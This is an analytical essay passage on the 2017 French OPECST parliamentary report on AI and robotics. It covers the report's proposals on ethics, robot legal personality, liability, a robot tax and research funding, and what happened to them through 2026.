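De Ganay and Gillot wanted to put these aims into a charter of AI and robotics, international if possible and European otherwise. It would codify good practice and limit how far robots and chatbots may imitate living beings. People should always know whether they are dealing with a machine or a human. The charter might also propose a ban on killer robots, but the rapporteurs thought arms conventions would suit this better. They were probably right, since a charter for engineers would not bind armies. Their other suggestion, the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, was odd because it covers only nuclear weapons.

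A charter has little force where people's interests conflict. The rapporteurs described a 2016 study in *Science* by Jean-François Bonnefon, Azim Shariff and Iyad Rahwan on self-driving cars. Participants mostly agreed that it was more moral for a car to sacrifice its passenger to save many lives, but they would rather buy one that protected its passengers at all costs. A manufacturer whose cars sacrificed passengers in such cases would therefore lose customers to one whose cars did not.

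In 2021, UNESCO's member states adopted a recommendation on the ethics of AI that is fairly close to the international charter. The duty to disclose became law under Article 50 of the AI Act, which requires providers to make sure that people know when they are interacting with an AI system, unless it is obvious. As Mills reported, the article has applied since 2 August 2026, and the EU did not postpone it. The Act sets no general limit on how lifelike a machine may be.

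Proposal 3 is to include ethics training in every higher-education course that deals with AI or robotics. The rapporteurs wanted workshops, debates and practical scenarios rather than a lecture course that students pass just by attending. Under proposal 4, a national institute for the ethics of AI and robotics would lead the public debate, coordinate research on explicability and make proposals to the authorities. Its members would include researchers, social scientists, associations and NGOs. Besides public funding, it could receive money from companies that aim to educate people about AI, and the rapporteurs gave the Partnership on AI as an example.

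Companies profit from AI and know it well, so there is a case for having them help pay to study its effects. But this institute would advise the state on rules for its own funders. The rapporteurs suspected some of these companies of distracting people from how they used personal data. If the rapporteurs were right, an institute that depended on the companies' money was a bad place to investigate this. A compulsory levy would have helped a good deal, as would a rule giving funders no say over appointments and research topics, but De Ganay and Gillot suggested neither.

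France got a similar body in December 2019, when a pilot committee on digital ethics started work under the national bioethics committee. The government made it permanent by decree in May 2024. It is a public advisory committee and, unlike the institute the rapporteurs proposed, does not coordinate research. The 2018 Villani report had also called for an ethics committee, so proposal 4 was at most one source of the idea.

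### Should a robot be a person?

On 16 February 2017, a month before OPECST adopted the report, the European Parliament passed a resolution on civil law rules for robotics, prepared by Mady Delvaux. It asked the Commission to consider several ways of compensating people injured by robots, including compulsory insurance and a compensation fund. The most controversial option was to eventually give the most sophisticated autonomous robots the status of "electronic persons", responsible for making good the damage they cause.

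In France, the lawyer Alain Bensoussan went further. He presided over an association for robot law and had drafted a charter that gave robots a special legal personality and a right to dignity, though that right covered only the personal data a robot stores. Planète Robots' *Vers les droits de l'homme de l'I.A* (2017) argues for a robot person with its own liability, insurance and "digital dignity". Bensoussan thought existing law was inadequate for machines that learn and have some freedom to decide. He even imagined robots might own the works they create.

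De Ganay and Gillot met him several times and were not convinced. They asked whether the legal person would be the whole robot or only its AI, which might move from one body to another. They compared this to the medieval idea that a king had two bodies, one mortal and one that passed to his successor. This objection is weak, because companies have no bodies at all and the law treats them as persons. Their stronger objection was that legal personality might let robot makers escape responsibility. A robot owns nothing unless somebody gives it money, so in practice an insurer or a fund would pay the victim, and the law can require insurance or a fund without making the robot a legal person.

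A study for the European Parliament (2016) had already dismissed legal personality for robots as science fiction. The Parliament later came to agree. In October 2020 it called for new liability rules for AI and stated that AI systems have no legal personality. The UNESCO recommendation of 2021 also advises states not to grant it.

### Who pays for a broken wrist

Because robots have no legal personality, a person or a company has to pay when a robot causes harm, for example if it grips an elderly man too hard while helping him out of bed and breaks his wrist. De Ganay and Gillot identified four existing liability regimes in French law that might apply.

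Under the rules on defective products, the manufacturer pays if the robot lacked the safety that people can legitimately expect, even if the manufacturer was not careless. This works well if the grip sensor was faulty, but less well if the robot learned to grip harder after months in the man's home, since it may have had no defect when it left the factory. The association euRobotics concluded in 2012 that these rules did not suit robots that learn and behave somewhat unpredictably.

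The regime for animals would treat the robot like a dog, with its owner or keeper paying for the injury. Liability for other people would treat it more like a child, with someone held liable in the parents' place. The fourth regime, liability for things, falls on the thing's "guardian", the person with the power to use, direct and control it. The lawyers Arnaud Touati and Gary Cohen doubted that anyone really directs or controls an autonomous system, and the rapporteurs said that a user may only be able to switch it on and off. Gélin and Guilhem asked whether the guardian would be the designer of the AI or the owner who trained it.

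Holding the owner liable also does little to help the man in this example if he owns the robot himself, because as its keeper or guardian he would be both the victim and the person who should pay.

The rapporteurs therefore suggested a "chain of responsibility", in which the maker of the robot's body, the designer of its AI, the owner and the user each bear a share that depends on the circumstances. If a worn motor broke the man's wrist, the maker would pay. If a software update caused the injury, the designer would pay, and if a care home owned the robot and had ignored a warning, it would bear at least part of the cost. This seems fair, but the man may have no way of finding out who was at fault. He needs to be able to claim from one of them, who can then recover the money from the others. The rapporteurs did not discuss this, but they suggested considering compulsory insurance, which would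 help him. The French insurers' federation told them that it was too early to say.

Companies were not always liable for their algorithms. In June 2013 the Cour de cassation ruled that Google was not responsible for words its search engine suggested, because an automatic process produced them and Google had not intended to express anything. If courts generally applied the same reasoning to robots, the man with the broken wrist would struggle to get compensation.

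In September 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI liability directive to help such victims. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume a causal link between a company's fault and what the AI did. Member states did not agree on it, and the Commission withdrew it in 2025. A revised product liability directive passed in 2024. It covers software, including AI, and takes into account a product's ability to keep learning after sale, which was euRobotics' main difficulty with the old rules. It applies to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026.

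### Retraining, and a contribution on robots

Forecasts of the share of jobs that would disappear ranged from 9% to 47%. France's employment advisory council thought fewer than 10% of French jobs were at risk but half might change significantly. In proposal 5, the rapporteurs asked for an ambitious policy of lifelong training. Companies would send employees on courses during working hours, perhaps every five years. People would also find new work designing, training, checking and repairing the machines. De Ganay and Gillot admitted that nobody knew whether AI would create more jobs than it destroyed, but they were convinced that humans and machines would cooperate happily.

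The social contributions that employers pay on wages fund much of France's welfare system, and retraining does not replace them. Speaking for herself, Gillot proposed considering social contributions on "autonomous agents", in addition to the existing ones, to the extent that they replace human jobs. She said Delvaux's report had given her the idea. De Ganay opposed any specific tax on AI or robots, arguing that it would send a bad signal and discourage research, innovation and economic activity. He said that value added tax and corporation tax already applied to these activities, and that the state should enforce them wherever they were not being applied.

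Later in the meeting, Senator Catherine Procaccia brought up Benoît Hamon, the Socialist candidate for president. Gillot replied that "my candidate" did propose a robot tax, but she did not think it was a good solution because it would send a negative signal for AI research. De Ganay had made the same argument against Gillot's own idea, which was not very different from Hamon's. Hamon wanted to tax the wealth that robots create, for example by applying social contributions to it, according to Renaissance Numérique (2022), and to use the money for measures such as a universal income. Gillot may have meant that her contributions would only replace lost revenue, whereas his tax would fund something new. She didn't explain, and this difference would probably matter less to a company than the amount it had to pay.

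Le Déaut asked where a robot ends and an ordinary machine begins. A cash machine replaces a bank clerk, and a combine harvester replaces many farm workers.

The idea of a robot tax has persisted despite these objections. *Les enjeux d'une taxe sur les robots* (2019), a working paper for France's pensions advisory council, the Conseil d'orientation des retraites, starts from the fear that robots could cause mass unemployment and so reduce contributions. More recently, an Assemblée nationale amendment proposed a robot tax to pay for social policies and training. *Proposition de loi relative à l'adaptation du système de cotisations sociales*, a bill by D'Intorni, Lelouis and colleagues (2025), closely resembles Gillot's suggestion but does not mention her.

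They answer Le Déaut's question by counting jobs instead of defining robots. A company would pay if its automated systems led mainly or directly to job losses, and an accountant would certify the number. If the data were insufficient, the charge would be based on the value the systems added or, failing that, on a flat rate for the sector. Pensions and unemployment insurance would receive 60% of the revenue, and the other 40% would go to reducing employers' contributions on human labour. The bill provides for a national trial in 2026 and 2027, before general application in 2028.

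Basing the contribution on lost jobs avoids arguments over whether machines such as combine harvesters should count, but it would penalise companies for having employed people in the past. A bank that replaced a thousand clerks with software would pay, while a new bank that had never hired clerks would pay nothing, even if both ended up with the same software and staff.

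## Research proposals and the report's reception in France, 2017–2026

De Ganay and Gillot thought that France trained excellent AI researchers but that foreign companies got much of the benefit. American companies led the field, even in basic research, and the rapporteurs thought Chinese companies might one day overtake them. Facebook had hired Yann LeCun, Google Geoffrey Hinton and Fei-Fei Li, and the Chinese search company Baidu had hired Andrew Ng away from Google. Some French researchers who had joined such companies refused to meet the rapporteurs.

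Machine learning needs many examples, and these companies' users supplied new ones every day, an advantage that public laboratories could hardly match. The companies also gave away some of their software, which attracted outside developers who helped improve it cheaply. China had led the world in deep learning publications for three years and was investing 100 billion yuan over three years in four AI-related projects.

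### How strong was French AI?

The government provisionally counted 230 public research teams and about 5,300 researchers working on AI in France, though the total depended a good deal on whether it included social scientists. De Ganay told OPECST that France also had 240 start-ups specialising in AI. That number is doubtful, because the examples in the written report include a British company, a Russian one and Intuitive Surgical, a large Californian maker of surgical robots.

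French AI start-ups were short of money. Between January 2014 and mid-October 2016, about thirty of them raised $108 million in total, while eight British ones raised $900 million, according to the investor Paul Strachman. He had also said, at a conference he organised in Paris in September 2016, that France had one of the most vibrant AI "ecosystems" anywhere. Mark Zuckerberg said much the same after Facebook opened a laboratory in Paris. Both men had an interest in praising France, but Facebook's choice of Paris over London is better evidence of the country's strength in AI than their praise.

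Mallat gave the most alarming testimony. In the written report, he said that almost all graduates of the specialised courses at the École normale supérieure (ENS) left France. When de Ganay repeated this to OPECST, he said "all". Neither version included figures or any indication of how many graduates later returned.

France does not always lose when foreign companies hire its researchers, though the rapporteurs called this plunder. The three founders of Mistral AI, the best-known French AI company, had worked for Google DeepMind or Meta before they started it in 2023. Gillot was less gloomy than the word "plunder" suggests. She pointed out that salaries were much higher in San Francisco than in Paris, but that San Francisco was also more expensive and Paris had good transport, health care and schools.

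The rapporteurs gave pay as the first reason for the departures, but none of their fifteen proposals was to raise it. This is probably the biggest gap in their research programme. Better courses and laboratories might persuade some people to stay, but better courses alone could simply produce more graduates for California. People in San Francisco had asked the rapporteurs to have France train more students for Silicon Valley.

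### Basic research and its cost

Proposal 6 was to restore basic research to an essential place and strengthen public research relative to private research, while encouraging the two to cooperate. De Ganay and Gillot argued that only basic research could explain why neural networks give the answers they do, or deal with bias in data. "Only" is too strong, since companies also do basic research, as the rapporteurs had just complained. A better argument is that companies have less reason to study a problem if the solution would mostly help their competitors or the public.

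The rapporteurs wanted projects to last longer than the usual three to five years. Gérard Sabah, a retired research director, told them that in France almost nobody except doctoral students could work on AI full time. He said a doctorate lasted three years at most, and those who then found university posts had many other duties, so long projects rarely made much progress. Gillot thought the common complaint about researchers' administrative work was contested and that somebody should measure the workload.

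The report's example of long-term funding was the Todai Robot, a Japanese project that had ten years from 2011 to build a program able to pass the University of Tokyo's entrance examination. In November 2016 the program failed for the fourth year running, but long-term funding is meant to let researchers fail several times and learn from it.

The rapporteurs also wanted to bring researchers together in large national projects instead of financing vision, robotics and decision-making separately. They had seen the risks of this approach in Geneva, at the Human Brain Project, a European attempt to simulate the human brain at a planned cost of €1.19 billion. In 2014, 130 scientists signed an open letter criticising the project's management, cost and lack of realism. The project ended in 2023 without simulating a human brain. A country that puts most of its money into a few large projects loses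 more when one of them is based on a mistaken idea, and the rapporteurs did not say how they would guard against this.

Jean-Gabriel Ganascia, the critic of the singularity, recommended smaller, simple partnerships between one company team and one public laboratory. He said that European programmes accepted fewer than 8% of applications, and sometimes only 2%, so applicants hired specialised companies to prepare their bids. He added that nobody seriously evaluated the results afterwards.

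Proposal 6 also included large national datasets for machine learning, on subjects such as the French language, the job market and health. The health insurance fund, the Paris hospitals, the national library and the employment agency could supply the material, with personal data anonymised. This was one of the rapporteurs' best ideas, because the state already held data that Google lacked. But health records are hard to anonymise fully, since a few dates and diagnoses may be enough to identify somebody.

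De Ganay and Gillot made no cost estimate of their own but quoted Bertrand Braunschweig, director of Inria's Saclay centre, who thought France needed about €100 million a year for ten years in public and private money combined. Google had paid $628 million for DeepMind in 2014, roughly six years of that budget.

### An Airbus for AI

In proposal 7, the rapporteurs called for European industrial champions on the model of Airbus and continued support for small companies. They warned against repeating the mistakes of Quaero, a project France had conceived in 2004 to develop search tools for text, images, sound and video. Quaero started in 2008 with German support and ended in 2013, leaving Google with a near-monopoly of search.

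The rapporteurs did not say what Quaero's mistakes were, which makes their warning hard to act on. It is also not obvious that the Airbus model suits AI. Airbus sells a small number of very expensive aircraft to airlines that keep them for decades, whereas people can change search engine in a few seconds. Governments can help companies grow by allowing mergers, which is why the rapporteurs suggested reconsidering the EU's strict competition rules. But merging two companies whose products were worse than Google's would not have improved either product.

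De Ganay and Gillot also wanted to consider protecting French companies and laboratories from foreign ones, without going as far as industrial nationalism. France can block some foreign takeovers, but many investors fund start-ups in the hope of selling them. If they could sell only to French buyers, they might invest less, and French start-ups were already short of money.

In proposal 8, the rapporteurs asked for research investment to favour socially useful discoveries in areas such as health, disability, infrastructure and disaster management. They wrote that applied research should not focus only on high-frequency trading. This is reasonable for applied research but a bad rule for basic research, whose uses nobody can foresee. Backpropagation, for example, took about thirty years to become very useful.

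### Centres, prizes, women and schools

France already had 138 higher-education courses on AI or related techniques and sixteen master's degrees at least loosely specialised in AI. Proposal 9 was to add more courses, both long and short, and to create at least one international and interdisciplinary centre of excellence. There might be two or three such centres, building on Inria, the ENS, the Mines-Télécom institute and a robotics laboratory in Toulouse. The centres could also be networks of existing laboratories, which would be quicker and cheaper to set up than a new campus but might change little except the name.

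French AI researchers were not well organised. The official learned society, the Association française pour l'intelligence artificielle (AFIA), had about 300 members and seemed rather inward-looking to the rapporteurs. An informal Paris group on machine learning had 5,205 members. Proposal 10 was to hold more national competitions with prizes, perhaps using the new public datasets, to bring people together. DARPA often used such competitions. Prizes are more useful for problems with a clear measure of success, such as accuracy in reading a set of medical scans, than for questions such as why neural networks work at all.

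Proposal 11, on diversity and women, described the problem but offered almost no solution. Women made up 28% of the digital workforce, compared with 48% in the rest of the economy, and many of them were secretaries, not engineers or technicians. De Ganay and Gillot rejected the excuse that the rest of computing was just as unbalanced. They mentioned a plan that the government had signed with about fifteen organisations in January 2017, but set no target and proposed no specific measure.

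In Proposal 12, the rapporteurs recommended compulsory computing lessons in primary and secondary schools, with some teaching on AI and robotics. Existing lessons were mostly optional. The rapporteurs also wanted stronger mathematics teaching and made teacher training a priority.

### France IA

The government presented its France IA strategy on 21 March 2017, a week after OPECST adopted the report. The government planned a programme to attract and keep researchers, shared computing facilities, and a public-private consortium to identify or create an interdisciplinary AI centre. It also aimed to have public and private investors put more than €25 million into each of ten French start-ups within five years. France would lead a bid for a European research project worth about €1 billion.

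Much of the government's plan resembles the report's proposals 6 to 10, but the government is unlikely to have taken it from the rapporteurs. Its seven working groups had started in January, while de Ganay and Gillot were still holding interviews. The plan clearly had some influence on the report. At the adoption meeting, de Ganay said that he and Gillot would add the plan to their report once they had the details, and the published text describes it.

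The rapporteurs supported France IA and wanted it to continue, but they criticised it for coming too late for the ten-year national strategies on research and higher education, which followed from a 2013 law. They also worried that France IA and the state's investment bodies would divide future money among narrow subfields, the "hyperspecialisation" they opposed in proposal 6. This second criticism was more practical because the government had not yet spent the money, while the criticism about timing was correct but of limited use by then.

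They also knew that earlier plans had disappointed, and hoped for clearer success than the Plan Calcul of 1966, which was meant to build a French computer industry, or the 1985 plan to bring computing to everyone. A 1978 report had recommended combining computers with telecommunications and helped launch the Minitel, a French network of home terminals, but the Internet eclipsed the Minitel in the 1990s.

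In *Les hauts et les bas du plan France Intelligence Artificielle*, Olivier Ezratty praised the France IA working groups for a very useful inventory of French research and foreign competition. He was less impressed by the enthusiasm for big data, which he said people discussed far more than they monetized. His criticism also applies to the rapporteurs' datasets, though data on health or employment can be worth collecting even if nobody makes money from it.

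Published reactions to the OPECST report itself from journalists, researchers or activists are hard to find, although De Ganay had told his colleagues that scientists were eagerly awaiting it. It came out less than six weeks before the first round of a presidential election and at almost the same time as the government's own plan, so it had to compete for attention. Even a later timeline of French public action on AI, by the Observatoire de l'IA (2022), wrongly dates the report's adoption to December 2017.

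### The Villani report and the 2018 strategy

After Emmanuel Macron won the election, his prime minister, Édouard Philippe, asked Cédric Villani in September 2017 to prepare a new national strategy. Villani was a Fields medallist, a newly elected deputy and the first vice-president of OPECST. In the foreword to his report, published in March 2018, he listed the OPECST report among the "excellent sources" his team had relied on, along with the France IA report and work by the data protection authority and the employment advisory council.

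This shows that his team knew the report, but not which ideas they took from it. Villani later praised its quality at an OPECST meeting in the 2018–19 session, where he named de Ganay, who was in the room, but not Gillot. Immediately afterwards, he said that "this report" had recommended coordination between ministries, a job the government gave to Bertrand Pailhès. He probably meant his own report, since such coordination is not among the 2017 report's fifteen proposals.

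Macron announced the strategy on 29 March 2018, with €1.5 billion of public money by 2022. That is several times Braunschweig's annual figure, although it also covered industrial projects. In 2019 the government chose four interdisciplinary AI institutes, in Paris, Grenoble, Toulouse and Nice. They closely resemble de Ganay and Gillot's proposal 9, including its use of existing laboratories. But France IA had also planned an interdisciplinary centre, and Villani had recommended a network of institutes. Nobody can say which of the three persuaded the government, because they made similar proposals within about a year and had talked to many of the same researchers.

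Villani went further than the rapporteurs on pay, recommending that France double starting salaries in public research. He also set a target of 40% women among students of digital subjects by 2020, while proposal 11 included no such commitment. In 2019 the government created a Health Data Hub to give researchers access to health data, much as proposal 6 suggested. It initially chose Microsoft to host the data, which conflicted with the aim of reducing dependence on American companies.

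Villani's report got a much more enthusiastic welcome than the one from OPECST. Ezratty collected company reactions that ranged from soothing platitudes to enthusiasm, and remarked that the dissenting opinions would come later. One of the enthusiastic companies was Snips, which worked on AI and privacy and hoped the report would help create French and European champions. De Ganay and Gillot had presented Snips as a promising French start-up. The American loudspeaker company Sonos made the kind of acquisition they had wanted to prevent when it bought Snips in 2019.

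Since September 2019, all pupils in the first year of the general and technological lycée have taken a course on digital science and technology, and older pupils have been able to specialise in computer science. The specialist course includes a simple machine-learning method called *k* nearest neighbours. To classify a new item, a program finds the *k* most similar items in a set of labelled examples and gives the new item the most common label among them. If *k* is five and three of the five most similar pictures show cats, the program labels the new picture a cat.

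The rapporteurs had asked for something like this in Proposal 12, but so had others. The Academy of Sciences had called for compulsory computing lessons in 2013, and the rapporteurs noted that the national curriculum council had been working on a new computing course since 2015. The reform would probably have happened without their proposal. It applied only to the lycée, so it left out much of what they wanted for younger children.

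### What OPECST did next

De Ganay and Gillot asked OPECST to continue its work on AI in 2017 and 2018, partly to see whether the government adopted their proposals. Jean-Yves Le Déaut, then its president, replied that members would first have to be re-elected and that somebody would have to refer the subject to the office again.

In practice, the office followed Villani's work. It heard his interim findings on 7 December 2017, according to OPECST's *Compte rendu n° 8* (2017), and he returned with the finished report on 5 April 2018. Its new president, Gérard Longuet, reminded OPECST of the earlier report when he introduced Villani. The decision to follow Villani's work was understandable, because he was the office's own vice-president and was writing the national strategy, so a second inquiry would have covered the same ground. But OPECST mostly listened to new proposals instead of checking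 what had happened to the old ones.

Gillot had left the Senate and could no longer press the matter there. She was then best known as chair of the national advisory council on disability, a post she held until early 2020. Her later public statements on AI, if any, are hard to find.

A full successor to the report appeared more than seven years later, in November 2024. In July 2023, for OPECST's fortieth anniversary, the governing bodies of both chambers had jointly asked it to study AI again. Such joint requests are rare, and the presidents of the two chambers, Yaël Braun-Pivet and Gérard Larcher, initiated this one. OPECST appointed two deputies and two senators as rapporteurs, with the stated aim of extending the 2017 work. Three of them signed the 2024 report, which dealt largely with generative AI, the kind that produces text and images.

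Sabatou and colleagues kept the earlier method of explaining the technology before discussing policy, and again covered the history of AI and its place in science fiction. Their work was much more international. They compared the French strategy with six others in the European Union and eleven elsewhere, and analysed about ten projects for global AI governance. In 2017, Delphine Bataille had asked how France compared with other countries and got no figures. Five of the 18 recommendations OPECST published in 2024 were for France to support at the international AI summit in Paris in February 2025, which partly addressed Fabienne Keller's earlier complaint that the proposals were too French.

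Expectations about money had changed even more. OPECST's *Compte rendu n° 188* (2024) records a March 2024 hearing with Philippe Aghion and Anne Bouverot, who chaired the government's AI Commission. The commission wanted about €5 billion a year for five years, fifty times the figure that de Ganay and Gillot had quoted, though for much more than research. The same month, OPECST joined the Senate's delegations on women's rights and on long-term planning for a conference on women and AI, a subject on which Bruno Sido had questioned the need for a proposal in 2017.

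OPECST has continued to work on AI since the Paris summit. Its president, Stéphane Piednoir, moderated a session on a common agenda and stronger governance at a Senate round table in September 2025, according to the Sénat's programme (2025). Michael McNamara, who co-chairs the European Parliament's working group on applying the AI Act, introduced the session. OPECST's *Compte rendu n° 222* (2026) records that the office held its hearing of 2 April 2026 partly to ask which innovations would serve which uses.

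Patrick Pérez, a witness at that hearing, runs Kyutai, a non-profit laboratory in Paris that publishes its research openly. It gives AI researchers a reason to stay in France, as de Ganay and Gillot had hoped public laboratories would. But it is privately funded. The French businessmen Xavier Niel and Rodolphe Saadé and Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt launched it in 2023 with about €300 million.
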